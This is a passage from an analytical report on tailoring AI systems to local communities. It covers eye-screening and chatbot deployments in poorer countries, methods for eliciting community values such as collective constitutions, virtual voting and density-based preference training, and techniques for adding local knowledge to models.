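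Poor images are a lasting part of screening outside well-equipped hospitals. In poorer countries, field workers with little training often screen people in medical camps, using handheld cameras and without dilating the pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites earlier research that found these conditions lowered the share of gradable images by about 20%.

False alarm rates also matter, and they vary widely between products. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes a comparison of eight commercial systems on about 200,000 English screenings. The systems detected 95.8% to 99.5% of cases at the most dangerous stage of the disease, but they also wrongly flagged 4.3% to 61.4% of screenings without visible disease. In the English model, a human grader checks each flagged case, so a false alarm takes some staff time. If every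 flag led to a 100 km journey, the system with the most false alarms could do more harm than good.

### What better general models can repair

Newer general models have removed some language problems. ChatGPT 3.5 scored zero on a standard measure of translation quality when a South African laboratory tested it on Zulu, according to Chatham House. PROMPTS trained its own model for African languages because its developers did not want mothers to wait for commercial models to improve. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues reported in 2026 that the leading commercial models had since overtaken PROMPTS' own model in Swahili. They give no scores, and Swahili has far more speakers than most African languages, so progress in other languages may be slower. In Ethiopia, FarmerChat's team found some support for Amharic but almost none for Oromo. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues nevertheless advise projects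 to make components easy to replace and not to spend heavily on faults that the next model may fix.

Better models will probably know more about local food, crops and customs. The table below gives a rough assessment of how much this progress could help with the failures above. The assessments are inferences from the cases, since nobody has tested them directly.

| Failure | What a better general model could do | What would remain |
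|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised dialect words | Learn words that appear in available text or recordings | Words that few people write down or record |
| Caesar salad in a rural lesson | Choose suitable national or regional examples | Details that only the class's own teacher knows |
| Missing benefit scheme | Find the rules online, if it can search and the state has published them | Someone must check that the rules are current |
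| Wrong lesson-plan format | Follow any format that someone supplies | The state decides the format and can change it |
| Hidden reading mistakes | Perhaps little, if it becomes better at guessing the intended word | A recogniser suited to assessment |
| Late replies from experts | Answer more questions without help | Staff for the questions it should not answer |
| Rejected eye images | Read some of the poorer images | Images too poor for anyone to read, slow internet and distant specialists |

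The test for missing context is to imagine that the system has every local fact. It works for the benefit scheme, because the answer would then have been right. It works less well for the late replies, because even if ASHABot had information on exactly how busy its experts were, there would still have been no expert available to answer. The people planning the service needed that information, because they could have hired staff for the task or promised less.

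Even when automation works well, it can leave staff with a lot of work. PROMPTS receives nearly 12,000 questions a day, and its AI handles around 80% of them, leaving about 2,400 for staff to answer. Shiksha Copilot needs teachers to review roughly 800 lesson plans for each of six grades in every state, or about 4,800 plans per state, and to repeat the review when the curriculum changes. An expert on the project said this work threatened its long-term survival. A better model would make fewer errors, but teachers might still have to read the plans to check for them.

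Some of the remaining limits have little to do with output quality. A judge must approve each LegalTranslateAI translation before the court releases it, and even then the translation carries a notice that it has no legal standing. More accurate translations would still have no legal standing unless the courts changed their rules. RAi UK notes that many of the obstacles its projects met, such as poor connectivity, also affect other digital technologies.

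Users' skills can also limit what they get from a capable model. ASHABot's team assumed that health workers who already used WhatsApp would need no training, then found that training was essential. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory. When volunteers used them, the results were worse than those from a Google search because of how the volunteers worded their prompts. A newer chatbot might narrow this gap by asking better questions, so the gap is less permanent than a staff shortage.

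AI can replace some scarce labour, so Varuvel Dennison and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude, as scholars did about One Laptop per Child, that it cannot substitute for missing institutions. A review in Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. The AI made a separate appointment for that examination unnecessary. But a patient with serious disease still needs treatment, and the review cites a long-standing public health rule that a country should be able to diagnose and treat a disease before it starts screening for it. Otherwise a screening programme may find people who are losing their sight and have nowhere to send them in time.

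## Methods for finding out what a community values

ASHABot's experts could tell from logs and user feedback that a benefit scheme was missing, but not what health workers and families wanted the bot to put first when, say, speed and caution conflicted. Learning those priorities requires asking people. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people value, such as interviews, votes or comparisons of sample answers. The Indonesian meetings that ranked households were one example. The methods for AI systems differ mainly in how much control they give the community. In some, people only describe what matters to them, while in others they make decisions or can stop the project.

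### Naming the qualities that matter

Developers usually judge a language model on qualities they chose themselves, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, instead let a group derive the qualities, which they call axes, from its own conversations with a model. They tried this on an assistant for school history with 11 MIT students, all US citizens, and 15 professionals from India. The method has four stages:

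1. Familiarize: participants learn what the model is for and practise labelling text. The examples come from an unrelated subject, so that the researchers don't suggest answers.
2. Interact: participants ask the model whatever they like within its intended use. The MIT students asked about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, for instance, and the Indian group about colonial rule and Kashmir.
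3. Reflect: participants label the model's answers with the values they see in them, then merge the labels into broader ones. Everyone also labels a few shared answers.
4. Discuss: the group compares its labels, agrees on a set of axes with definitions and examples, and ranks them.

One of the shared answers described Thanksgiving as a harvest festival that goes back to a meal the Pilgrims ate with the Wampanoag. The MIT students' labels for it ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased". A single quality score would have hidden that disagreement.

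The MIT group ended with six axes and the Indian group with eleven. Both wanted sources, empathy and answers at the right level of difficulty. Only the MIT group had an axis for stating the limits of the model's knowledge. The Indian group, unlike the MIT group, wanted the model to challenge questions based on false premises and thought it useful for teachers to be able to change the school of historical thought behind an answer. "Bias" mostly meant religious and colonial bias to the Indian group, and racial bias and cultural framing to the MIT group.

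Identifying an axis does not establish where a model should fall on it. Two communities can agree that cultural context matters but want different contexts, and one participant found it hard to discuss the axes without taking a position on them. The task was also unfamiliar, and early participants produced labels such as "summary" and "introduction" until the researchers improved the training. Only six of the MIT students and 12 of the Indian professionals joined the final discussion. The Indian group lost time to technical problems, so its list may be longer partly because it had less time to merge entries. Soni and colleagues did not choose the groups to be representative, and they leave training a model on the axes and testing whether the same people prefer it to later work.

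Judging sample conversations requires less of participants. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *STELA* with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. The researchers chose themes and dialogues between a person and an AI system. Each group discussed what was good or bad about the system's replies, and the researchers derived rules for the system from what people said. Participants needed no training in labeling text, and a concrete reply is easier to object to than an abstract value. The weakness, as Soni and colleagues imply, is that researchers pick both the themes and the dialogues. A participant raised Kashmir in the history pilot, but with preselected dialogues it would have come up only if a researcher had thought of it.

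### Voting on principles

People can also write a model's rules themselves. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. In 2023, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

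Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The main difference Anthropic measured was that the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

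CIP's *Community Models* describes a later version that any group can use with an open-source model. Members propose principles and vote on them through Polis, an online polling tool. The software finds groups of people who vote alike, and a principle enters the constitution only if it has high support in every group. When a user asks a question, the model consults the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it.

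As an example of this voting rule, suppose 100 people vote, the software finds one group of 80 and another of 20, and a principle needs 60% support in each group.

| Principle | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Everyone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend outside experts first | 95% | 10% | 78% | Fails |
| Explain ideas with local examples | 75% | 70% | 74% | Passes |
| Respect a custom that mainly the smaller group keeps | 20% | 100% | 36% | Fails |

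Under simple majority rule, the first principle would have passed against the wishes of nearly everyone in the smaller group. The third row shows the method's limit: although a minority can block a rule it dislikes, it can't obtain one that the majority doesn't care about. A minority has a veto only if the software identifies it as a group, and the software might miss five people with a shared concern.

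CIP tried the method with several communities and describes three: Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and the Second Life Project, whose members are returning to society after long prison terms. Therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents, so standard advice can put a former prisoner at risk. In its constitution, the Second Life Project group told the model to put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer. CIP is probably right to doubt that an outside panel of experts would have thought of this rule.

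All three communities finished their constitutions, but many of the people who wrote them hardly used the resulting chatbots. CIP thinks most people use AI alone and can get what they want from an ordinary chatbot by writing a better prompt. It also found that people agreed easily on phrases like "be respectful" but had trouble saying how a model should behave differently. CIP now recommends starting with specific failures of existing models, and using collective rules for systems that individuals can't steer, such as a hospital's triage software or a school district's AI tutors. This recommendation is plausible, but CIP doesn't describe any deployment that followed it and gives no figures for participation or use, so the main evidence for it is that the chatbots were little used.

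### Models that vote on people's behalf

A constitution still leaves the model to decide what each principle means in a given case. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had stakeholders' preferences determine the individual decisions. They worked with a non-profit that sends volunteers to collect surplus food and must choose which organisation receives each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the non-profit's staff took part. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in such things as distance and poverty. From a person's choices, the researchers could estimate a personal scoring formula of roughly this form:

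score = w₁ × distance + w₂ × poverty rate + w₃ × time since last donation + …

The weights, w₁, w₂ and so on, differ from person to person. When a donation arrives, each person's formula ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by Borda count, which is also how training on pooled data combines preferences under certain conditions. *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls a closely related food-rescue system a "virtual democracy", because the organisation can use virtual voters instead of consulting everyone about every delivery.

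In a hypothetical example, three people's formulas each rank the same three recipients. A recipient gets two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third.

| Recipient | Volunteer driver | Pantry manager | Staff member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North pantry (nearest) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| East shelter (poorest area) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| West church (longest wait) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

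Each person has a different favourite, and the church wins because nobody puts it last. If the pantry manager's vote counted three times, the shelter would win by 7 points to 6. Lee and colleagues therefore also asked stakeholders how much each group's votes should count.

Pooled training data contains a similar weighting, but it depends on who happened to do the judging. In this method the weights are explicit, and people can inspect the formula used to vote on their behalf and object to it. Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that the process improved how the algorithm distributed food.

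Like any objective, the formulas leave out whatever nobody has recorded, such as whether a pantry turns some people away. A formula also keeps producing the same votes after its owner has changed their mind, unless someone updates it. And a majority can still vote for something that harms a minority. Bondi and colleagues give the example of a town where most people favour a heavily polluting factory that would harm the few who live beside the site.

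### Settling values during use

All these methods collect values before people start using the finished system, when they may not know what they will object to. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked how users would like to influence a model while using it. For two weeks before a workshop, 12 people who used language models for research kept a diary of answers that did not fit the situation. They recorded what they had asked for, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended. In the workshop, they discussed which values each incident had put at risk, chose one kind of misalignment and designed controls to address it.

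The incidents were mostly ordinary failures such as invented references, overconfident code fixes and, in one case, a search for movements against slavery that returned mainly American ones. In a more serious incident, a participant asked about plans for handling distress among people in a mental-health study, and the model suggested that excluding people in crisis would not match her approach. She and her group then set a goal of working carefully with vulnerable people. Few participants would have listed such values unprompted, and the diary gave them specific incidents to reason from.

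The designs included a map of the places an answer drew on, sliders for trading one value against another, a shared library of prompts, and daily limits on use. Some participants wanted the option of not using the model at all. Arzberger and colleagues count this as a legitimate way of protecting a value. They think existing techniques could support many of the controls, but they did not build or test any of them.

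This method gives users a lot of say over their own conversations but much less over anyone else's. A slider would help a researcher who dislikes American sources, but not an applicant whose application another user is assessing with the same model. The method also makes more work for users, which some participants didn't want. One had no interest in learning prompt techniques. Arzberger and colleagues say that taking part should be optional and should not relieve developers of responsibility for bad defaults.

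### Consultation that can end a project

A community may decide that it does not want the system. Bondi and colleagues propose a framework in which its representatives have the right to end the project, as do the designers and other partners. The partners agree on this right at the start, along with the expected risks, benefits and timescale.

The framework relies on the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. It judges a policy by what people are actually able to do and be, such as moving about safely, taking part in politics or staying healthy. A legal right is not enough if a person lacks the money, skills or surroundings to use it. The approach also considers each person's position, so a gain for most people doesn't automatically justify a loss for a few. Bondi and colleagues apply it to software that predicts where crime will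 occur. Extra police may make residents safer from armed robbery but also reinforce unequal treatment of vulnerable groups, a trade-off that total crime figures would not reveal.

The researchers and their first partners identify every group the project affects and try to include at least one member of each. Participants discuss which of people's capabilities the system should expand, giving priority to the most vulnerable, and later judge whether it did so. Bondi and colleagues prefer discussion to a simple vote and hope it will reveal decisions everyone can reasonably accept. They pose their guidelines as open questions because a checklist can become a superficial seal of approval.

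The framework offers no clear guidance for when discussion fails to produce agreement. Researchers using it are also supposed to follow the community's consensus while protecting individuals' basic entitlements, and these aims may conflict if the community agrees on something a system should not do. Identifying everyone affected is also difficult. Bondi and colleagues describe workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai that included health officials, non-profits, companies and researchers, but their list does not mention patients.

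### What people asked for in four places

Two studies consulted people about AI in the places where they live. In one of them, *Making good* (2025), O'Keeffe, Kambo and colleagues worked with 47 people in Belfast, Brixton (in south London) and Southampton for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Two local residents in each place helped design the research and recruit participants. Workshop participants discussed what they thought was good for society before they discussed AI, which made it easier for them to reject the technology.

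People in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton wanted AI to treat everyone fairly, meet human and community needs, consider future generations, and be used only where it was necessary and effective. They didn't think benefiting the majority was enough. Many in the Belfast group had moved there from other countries, and they stressed acceptance of newcomers. People in Brixton expected unfair treatment from public services, while those in Southampton put more weight on individual freedom. At least two participants in each place had experienced exclusion linked to learning disabilities or neurodivergence. Some of them were among the most enthusiastic about AI, which had cut the time they needed for some emails from a day to a few minutes.

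For *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (2026), Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues held three full-day workshops with a local youth organisation in Ocean View, a township in Cape Town. The apartheid government created Ocean View in 1968 for people it had forced out of nearby areas. Participants wanted free AI that worked offline and spoke Afrikaaps, the local way of speaking. They designed a door that checks fingerprints and warns the household of visitors, and an app that helps people study or find work and prints out a plan. Someone had complained that job sites kept suggesting work too far away. Test questions for one prototype included the date of the next pension payment.

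Cost came up repeatedly. One participant asked, "R50 towards the robot or R50 towards bread?" (R50 is about $3). Older people also worried that the young would stop coming to them for advice.

The British principles and the South African designs probably differ as much because of the questions asked as because of where they were asked. O'Keeffe and colleagues asked what "public good" meant, while Oluwatuyi and colleagues asked participants to imagine an AI system that would solve local problems. The second question produces ideas a developer can use, but it rests on the assumption that the solution is AI. A group worried about the price of bread might have preferred to spend the money on something other than AI. Oluwatuyi and colleagues may also have influenced the designs by showing participants an AI-managed system for growing plants without soil. The farming group later designed an AI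 water filter that could supply such a system.

### Who is in the room

Each study reached only part of its community. Arzberger and colleagues recruited through their own academic networks. Men were overrepresented in both CALMA groups, whereas O'Keeffe and colleagues struggled to recruit men from poorer backgrounds and had mostly women in Belfast and Brixton. In Ocean View, attendance fell from 24 to 18 to 12, and only the 12 people at the final workshop were asked what the whole community, a township of perhaps 40,000, needed.

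Random selection would remove some of these biases but would include few people from small groups. If former long-term prisoners made up 0.5% of a country, a representative sample of 1,000 would contain about five, too few to form a voting group or explain their situation to the rest. Local recruitment can find such people. In the British study, a quarter of the participants said they had a disability, and a third said they had experienced poverty. A random sample has the better claim to represent residents on a rule that will bind a whole city, but it makes more sense to ask people on parole how a system might affect them.

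People who attend a group discussion may still have little influence on it. Soni and colleagues warn that such discussions can reproduce the inequalities of the wider society, and suggest smaller sessions for people whom others tend to ignore. In Ocean View, each breakout group had a facilitator from the local organisation who knew the participants. This may have helped shy people to speak, but it could also have discouraged criticism of the organisation's plans.

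### Pay and influence

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a project look legitimate without giving them real influence. They also point out that much participation is labour, because people label data and correct systems every day, often without pay or without knowing it.

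Payment varied a good deal among the studies here. Soni and colleagues paid $17 an hour. In Ocean View, each person received about $12 in phone credit for trying out AI tools and about $18 for taking part in all the workshops. If the $18 covered all three days, it came to a dollar an hour or less. Differences in prices and wages between the countries probably don't explain the whole gap. *I Participate, Therefore We Benefit* (Farao, van Riel and colleagues, 2026) describes payment as often the main ethical point of contact between researchers in this field and low-income communities. Bondi and colleagues add that people who shape a project deserve credit as well as compensation. The studies in Britain and Ocean View named local partners as co-authors.

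Fair pay addresses the complaint about labour but not the one about influence, since a company can pay participants well and still ignore them. A better safeguard is for organisers to state in advance which decisions participants can make, and to report afterwards what changed as a result. CALMA's pilots were research and gave participants no power over a product. WeBuildAI gave participants more power, because their formulas could determine where food went.

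*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) is more sympathetic to participation, but argues that it can't replace democratic government, that powerful organisations can co-opt it, and that there is no agreed way to measure its success. The last point applies to most of the methods above. Researchers can show that people produced axes, rules or designs, and often that they valued the experience, but seldom that the community ended up with a better system. CIP's experience suggests that enthusiasm for writing the rules poorly predicts whether people will use the result.

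Defenders of participation can reply that its value does not depend entirely on the finished system. The rule about parole officers is useful to know whether or not anyone uses that chatbot, and a developer who never asked would probably not have learned it. This is a good argument for consulting people, but it doesn't show that the consultation gave them any power.

### How far communities can shape a general model

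Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that participation works best when people can discuss a particular use in a particular setting. A foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind most current chatbots, has no such setting. Its developers can't list everyone it will affect, and participants can't foresee every use, so better workshops can't solve the problem. A few companies also control the training, which leaves a farming district with little chance of influencing the model behind its advice app.

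Collective Constitutional AI is a partial counterexample, since it did use the public's principles to train a general model. But the participants were sampled from one country, and Anthropic decided how to turn their votes into training. The principles also had to be broad enough for every use, so a rule about parole officers would probably have been left out.

Suresh and colleagues propose a layer between the general model and the individual application. Organisations in one field, such as health care or journalism, would share data, rules and oversight suited to that field, and the people affected would help shape them. Each hospital or newsroom could then build on this shared work. CIP's proposal to concentrate on schools, hospitals and courts is similar. Both offer people little hope of influencing the general model, but some influence over what an institution does with it.

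That seems a sensible trade for many decisions. A hospital can decide that its system must never turn a patient away without a human review, whichever model it uses. But some requests depend on the model itself. Even if the residents of Ocean View voted unanimously for a voice assistant that speaks Afrikaaps, they would still need a model that could understand their speech.

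## Methods for building local knowledge and values into a system

Two methods can adapt a model's behaviour to what a community has said it wants. In-context adaptation uses the model's inputs, such as instructions, glossaries and retrieved documents, and doesn't change its parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds to an input. In-weight adaptation changes the parameters through further training.

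In-context adaptation is usually cheaper than in-weight adaptation and easier to undo. Three of the eight projects that Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied (VetBot, CataractBot and ASHABot) used only in-context adaptation, and PROMPTS and ReadAI turned to in-weight adaptation only when cheaper methods fell short. Either kind of adaptation can supply missing context or change the system's aim, so a method's price does not indicate which failure it repairs.

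### Instructions and glossaries

The cheapest method is to write instructions that go to the model with every question. These can supply local knowledge, as VetBot's list of dialect words for "fever" did. They can also change the model's aim. VetBot's team wanted its advice to suit low-income farmers' budgets, and an instruction to suggest only treatments they can afford would make the model give more weight to cost. ASHABot's instructions set a friendly, informal tone to match how health workers talk to patients.

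A model may not fully follow an instruction, because its training affects how well it complies. When van Nuenen told models to write like members of a Reddit community, their writing became more like the community's in some ways and less like it in others.

A glossary can give a system local knowledge, but not local values. Farmers in the Indian state of Bihar often use Bhojpuri words in place of Hindi ones, and language models handle Hindi far better. FarmerChat's team worked with Bhojpuri-speaking farmers' advisers to list the words that farmers commonly substitute. The software replaces each listed word with its Hindi equivalent before the model processes the question. This took much less work than training a Bhojpuri model.

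The glossary method requires people to also use a well-supported language, so it would do little for Oromo speakers in Ethiopia who do not. It works on text, so it cannot help if the speech recogniser has already transcribed a word incorrectly. It also treats Bhojpuri as a set of differences from Hindi, which is fine for pest advice but might not satisfy speakers who want a service in their own language.

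### Retrieval from local documents

FarmerChat searches its documents using retrieval-augmented generation, which turns each passage and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then picks the passages closest to the question. A store of local documents gives the system local knowledge. Restricting the store can also change the aim of the system's answers, as with the natural-farming documents in Andhra Pradesh, provided the model answers from the passages rather than from what it learned in training.

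Several projects keep their documents in English because search makes more mistakes in languages with little training data, so local material has to be translated. Since 2008, Digital Green has distributed thousands of videos made by farmers, and FarmerChat draws on their transcripts. Software translates the transcripts into English, and people check the result. One farmer's explanation may therefore pass through English before it reaches another farmer, and local terms can be lost in each translation.

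Each extra step also takes time. ASHABot translates before and after its search, and its team asked health workers to wait at least 30 seconds before sending another message.

Developers also have to decide how local to make a system's content. Shiksha Copilot's experts divided the state of Karnataka into three regions (North, South and Coastal) that differ in dialect, food, climate, plants and animals. The system puts examples from several regions into each lesson plan and lets the teacher choose. This is sensible if teachers have time to choose, since a developer could not do so for every village.

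### Combining existing models

A team can also use different models for different parts of the job. GPT-4 wrote good lesson plans in English but performed poorly in Kannada, Karnataka's main language. Sarvam 2B, a model for Indian languages, wrote fluent Kannada but weaker lessons. Shiksha Copilot's developers therefore had GPT-4 write each plan in English and Sarvam 2B translate it. Ordinary translation software worked for short sentences but not for whole lesson plans, so the team also trained an Indian-language model on long academic passages.

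This pipeline produces fluent Kannada but doesn't adapt the lesson's content to the local context, because GPT-4 writes that content in English before the translation starts. If the English plan mentions a Caesar salad, the Kannada version will too, unless an instruction or a teacher removes it.

FarmerChat's team treats its speech recogniser as replaceable. Whenever a new one appears, the team tests it on farmers' recordings by comparing its output with transcripts that people have checked. The score penalises mistakes in the names of crops, pests and diseases, and in units and numbers, which together make up about a fifth of the words farmers use. The team then picks the best recogniser for each language. This method requires people to collect and transcribe recordings, but not to train a recogniser.

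### Further training

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the outputs in a set of examples more probable. In continued pre-training, the examples are ordinary text, such as more Hausa for a model that has seen little of it. In instruction tuning, they are requests paired with good answers. Fine-tuning is a general term for further training on a narrower set of examples. The effect depends on the examples used. Hausa text mainly adds knowledge, while examples of refusing a dangerous request change the model's aim.

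A cheaper version, LoRA, leaves the original parameters as they are and trains a small addition, called an adapter. If W is one of the model's grids of numbers, the adapted model uses

W + B × A

where B and A are much smaller grids. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 8 columns and A 8 rows. Training then adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

FarmerChat's developers found that fine-tuned models gave answers better suited to farming but cost a lot to train and run. Adapters kept much of the improvement for less money, but the team did not use them because they slowed the answers too much. In principle, an engineer can avoid the delay by adding the adapter's weight update (B × A) to the model's original weights (W) in advance. The service then needs a full copy of the model for each adaptation, which removes some of the saving.

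Collecting and preparing data requires a lot of labour. A FarmerChat developer estimated that it takes about 80% of the effort in fine-tuning. The organisation behind ReadAI built its own speech recogniser because existing ones, designed for adults, performed poorly on children. Field staff and partner organisations collected about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children, or roughly 50 seconds per child. The project used trained annotators as well as 2,900 volunteers, who labelled 33,000 samples in 475 hours, or about ten minutes per volunteer. It also obtained parental consent, which Indian law requires for the use of a child's data.

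The ReadAI team could not record children everywhere, so it chose districts where people speak many mother tongues, including ten in Uttar Pradesh, a state of more than 200 million people. Training changed both the recogniser's knowledge and its aim, because it learned how children sound and also had to preserve their mistakes. The finished model runs on the assessor's own device and works without an internet connection, unlike a service that sends every recording to a remote model.

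### Routing questions to people

PROMPTS, the text-message service for mothers, combined training with a rule about who answers. Its team further pre-trained a language model on African languages, then tuned it on instructions. To make the model safer, the team included examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

The project's own classifier sends each message to the language model or the help desk and gives it an emergency-risk score. The model answers questions that are neither medical nor urgent, and staff answer the rest. The model's Swahili answers could go to mothers without review, but a staff member checked its Hausa answers until the developers trusted them.

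Routing reduces the number of questions on which gaps in the language model's knowledge of pregnancy can cause harm, but it does not fill those gaps. It works only because PROMPTS has staff to answer the questions it diverts. The classifier can also miss urgent questions. If 1% of the service's 12,000 daily questions were urgent and the classifier caught 95% of those (both figures are invented), six urgent questions a day would still go to the model. The team could catch more by lowering the risk score at which a message goes to staff, but staff would then have more messages to answer. Setting that score requires a value judgment about missed emergencies and longer queues, which a developer can make without noticing.

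### Learning from the replies a community accepts

Most of these methods supply knowledge. To train a model on a community's values, developers usually ask people to compare answers, but many communities cannot pay for this or have good reasons to avoid it. For example, rating distressing replies could harm members of a support group for people with eating disorders. Gerard and Volkova (2026) propose in *Density-Guided Response Optimization* to learn from what an online community has already accepted. They assume that replies members upvote, answer and leave in place are closer to the community's norms than replies members ignore or remove.

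The method has five steps:

1. Collect replies that the community has accepted, along with the posts they answered.
2. Turn every post and reply into a list of numbers, as in retrieval, so that similar texts lie close together.
3. For a new post, find the most similar earlier posts (150 in the main tests) and take the accepted replies to them.
4. Score each candidate reply by how densely those accepted replies cluster around it.
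5. Pair a higher-scoring candidate with a lower-scoring one, and train the language model to prefer the first. The training uses direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model.

The density of a candidate x is

density(x) = (1/n) × [K(x, x₁) + K(x, x₂) + … + K(x, xₙ)]

where x₁ to xₙ are the accepted replies to similar posts. K measures closeness and equals e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²), where d is the distance between two replies and σ sets how quickly closeness fades. Gerard and Volkova use the logarithm of the density, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

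Suppose ten accepted replies to similar posts lie along a line, nine gentle ones at 0 and one blunt one at 3, and σ is 1. The candidates then score as follows:

| Candidate reply | Position | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0 | 0.90 |
| Blunt | 3 | 0.11 |
| Off-topic | 6 | 0.001 |

The method correctly ranks the off-topic reply last, but it also trains the model to prefer gentle replies to blunt ones, although the community accepted both. Each accepted reply counts once in the formula, so the blunt reply would rank below a more common kind even if members valued it most. Because density measures what is usual among accepted replies, it can miss the preferences of a minority within the community, much as pooled training data does.

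Gerard and Volkova tested the idea on Reddit communities where votes show which of two replies members preferred. They compared local density, which uses replies to similar posts, with global density, which uses a random sample of the community's replies, and with a reward model trained on labelled preferences. The table shows how often each method picked the preferred reply. Guessing would score 50%.

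| Community | Global density | Local density | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/askbaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |

Local density performed better than global density in every community, which suggests that norms depend on the situation. Local density did nearly as well as the labelled model for historians but much worse for social science and cooking. It was more accurate where voters agreed more strongly.

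These results support a weaker claim than the method's name implies. The test estimated density from both the preferred and the less preferred replies, so it showed that members tend to prefer typical replies, but not that density can separate what a community accepts from what it rejects. The labels also came from votes, so they share some of the biases that density might have.

The researchers then trained small language models for eating-disorder groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and for Russian-language groups that discuss a conflict on the social network VK. AI judges preferred the density-trained model to an unadapted one in 72–81% of comparisons, to a model with community examples in its prompt in 60–66%, and to a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the community's text in only 54–58%. (For the Reddit group, the paper gives the last figure as 53.8% in its results table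 and 58.8% in its text.) Most of the benefit may therefore come from training on the community's writing, with density adding a little.

The AI judges' combined verdict matched the majority of three human experts in 78% of 200 sample cases, so the judges were reasonable substitutes for the experts. But they judged only whether a reply was relevant and sounded authentic, not whether it helped anyone. In an eating-disorder group, a reply could be relevant and sound authentic but still encourage someone to eat less.

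### Who counts as accepting

Gerard and Volkova themselves raise the main objection, that acceptance may reflect power or silence. Moderators decide which replies stay up. The data doesn't capture members who only read, or people who left because they disliked the tone. An organised group can use upvotes to get its views into the training data. If a community accepts misinformation or cruelty, the method teaches the model to reproduce it, and nothing in the training corrects this.

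The researchers therefore recommend the method only for stable communities that are large enough to measure and whose values are compatible with the system's purpose. They say that without the community's consent, governance and a means of redress, people should use the method to study norms, not to deploy a model. This is a strict condition because the method is attractive for not requiring anyone to be asked.

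Workshops and votes also miss many of the people affected, while behavioural data at least covers people who would never attend a workshop. One compromise would be to show community members a sample of the pairs that density produces and let them reject the bad ones. This would bring back only a small part of the labelling that the method avoids.

Each pair also needs a check that the preferred reply makes sense. Gerard and Volkova describe a discussion about whether pharmacies can safely sell their own versions of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. Both candidate replies were poor, and the method ranked the one that explained the keto diet higher. When no candidate is close to anything the community has accepted, the ranking is mostly noise, but the model is trained on it in the same way as on any other ranking.

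### Recording the reasons behind an answer

When people accept a reply or choose one answer over another, their choice does not show why they liked it. Yao and colleagues examined people's explanations of their choices in an existing set of conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% accuracy, though people may have omitted some reasons.

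Yao and colleagues' own four-country dataset, Re³Culture, records the reasons separately. It is not a training method, and the paper reports no model trained on it in its main results. Its contribution is a more precise target for training. Each participant works through these steps:

1. Choose a topic, such as family, and write three to five principles about how people should behave.
2. Choose a question that is realistic, important in the participant's culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere.
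3. Select the values that bear on the question and rank them.
4. Write an answer guided by that ranking, and list answers to avoid.

Participants do this once for their own views and once for what they believe their community expects. The dataset contains more than 20,000 principles and 6,000 questions about particular situations.

The ranking helps distinguish people who reach the same conclusion for different reasons. For example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first stressed accuracy and the second stressed public safety and social order. A model trained only on their conclusions would treat them as the same, but they might disagree about an accurate report that could cause panic.

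People's answers to general value questionnaires predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation about 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. Averaged over the four countries, participants gave conformity more weight than independence in questions of law and rights, but much less in questions about their own life choices. An instruction such as "this community values conformity" would therefore mislead a model on questions about personal life choices.

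An AI judge rated 95.3% of the written answers as consistent with the participant's ranked values. High agreement was to be expected, because participants had just ranked the values and been told to follow them. When the researchers swapped the top two values, 84.5% of the answers were still rated consistent. The order made some difference, but most answers fit either order.

Collecting such data takes a lot of work, and the communities in Re³Culture are whole countries. The researchers also used a language model to keep only the questions on which cultures seemed likely to differ, so the dataset may exaggerate cultural differences. A village could use the same procedure on a smaller scale, with its own questions, and put the resulting principles in a model's instructions before paying for any training.

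### Separate models for separate communities

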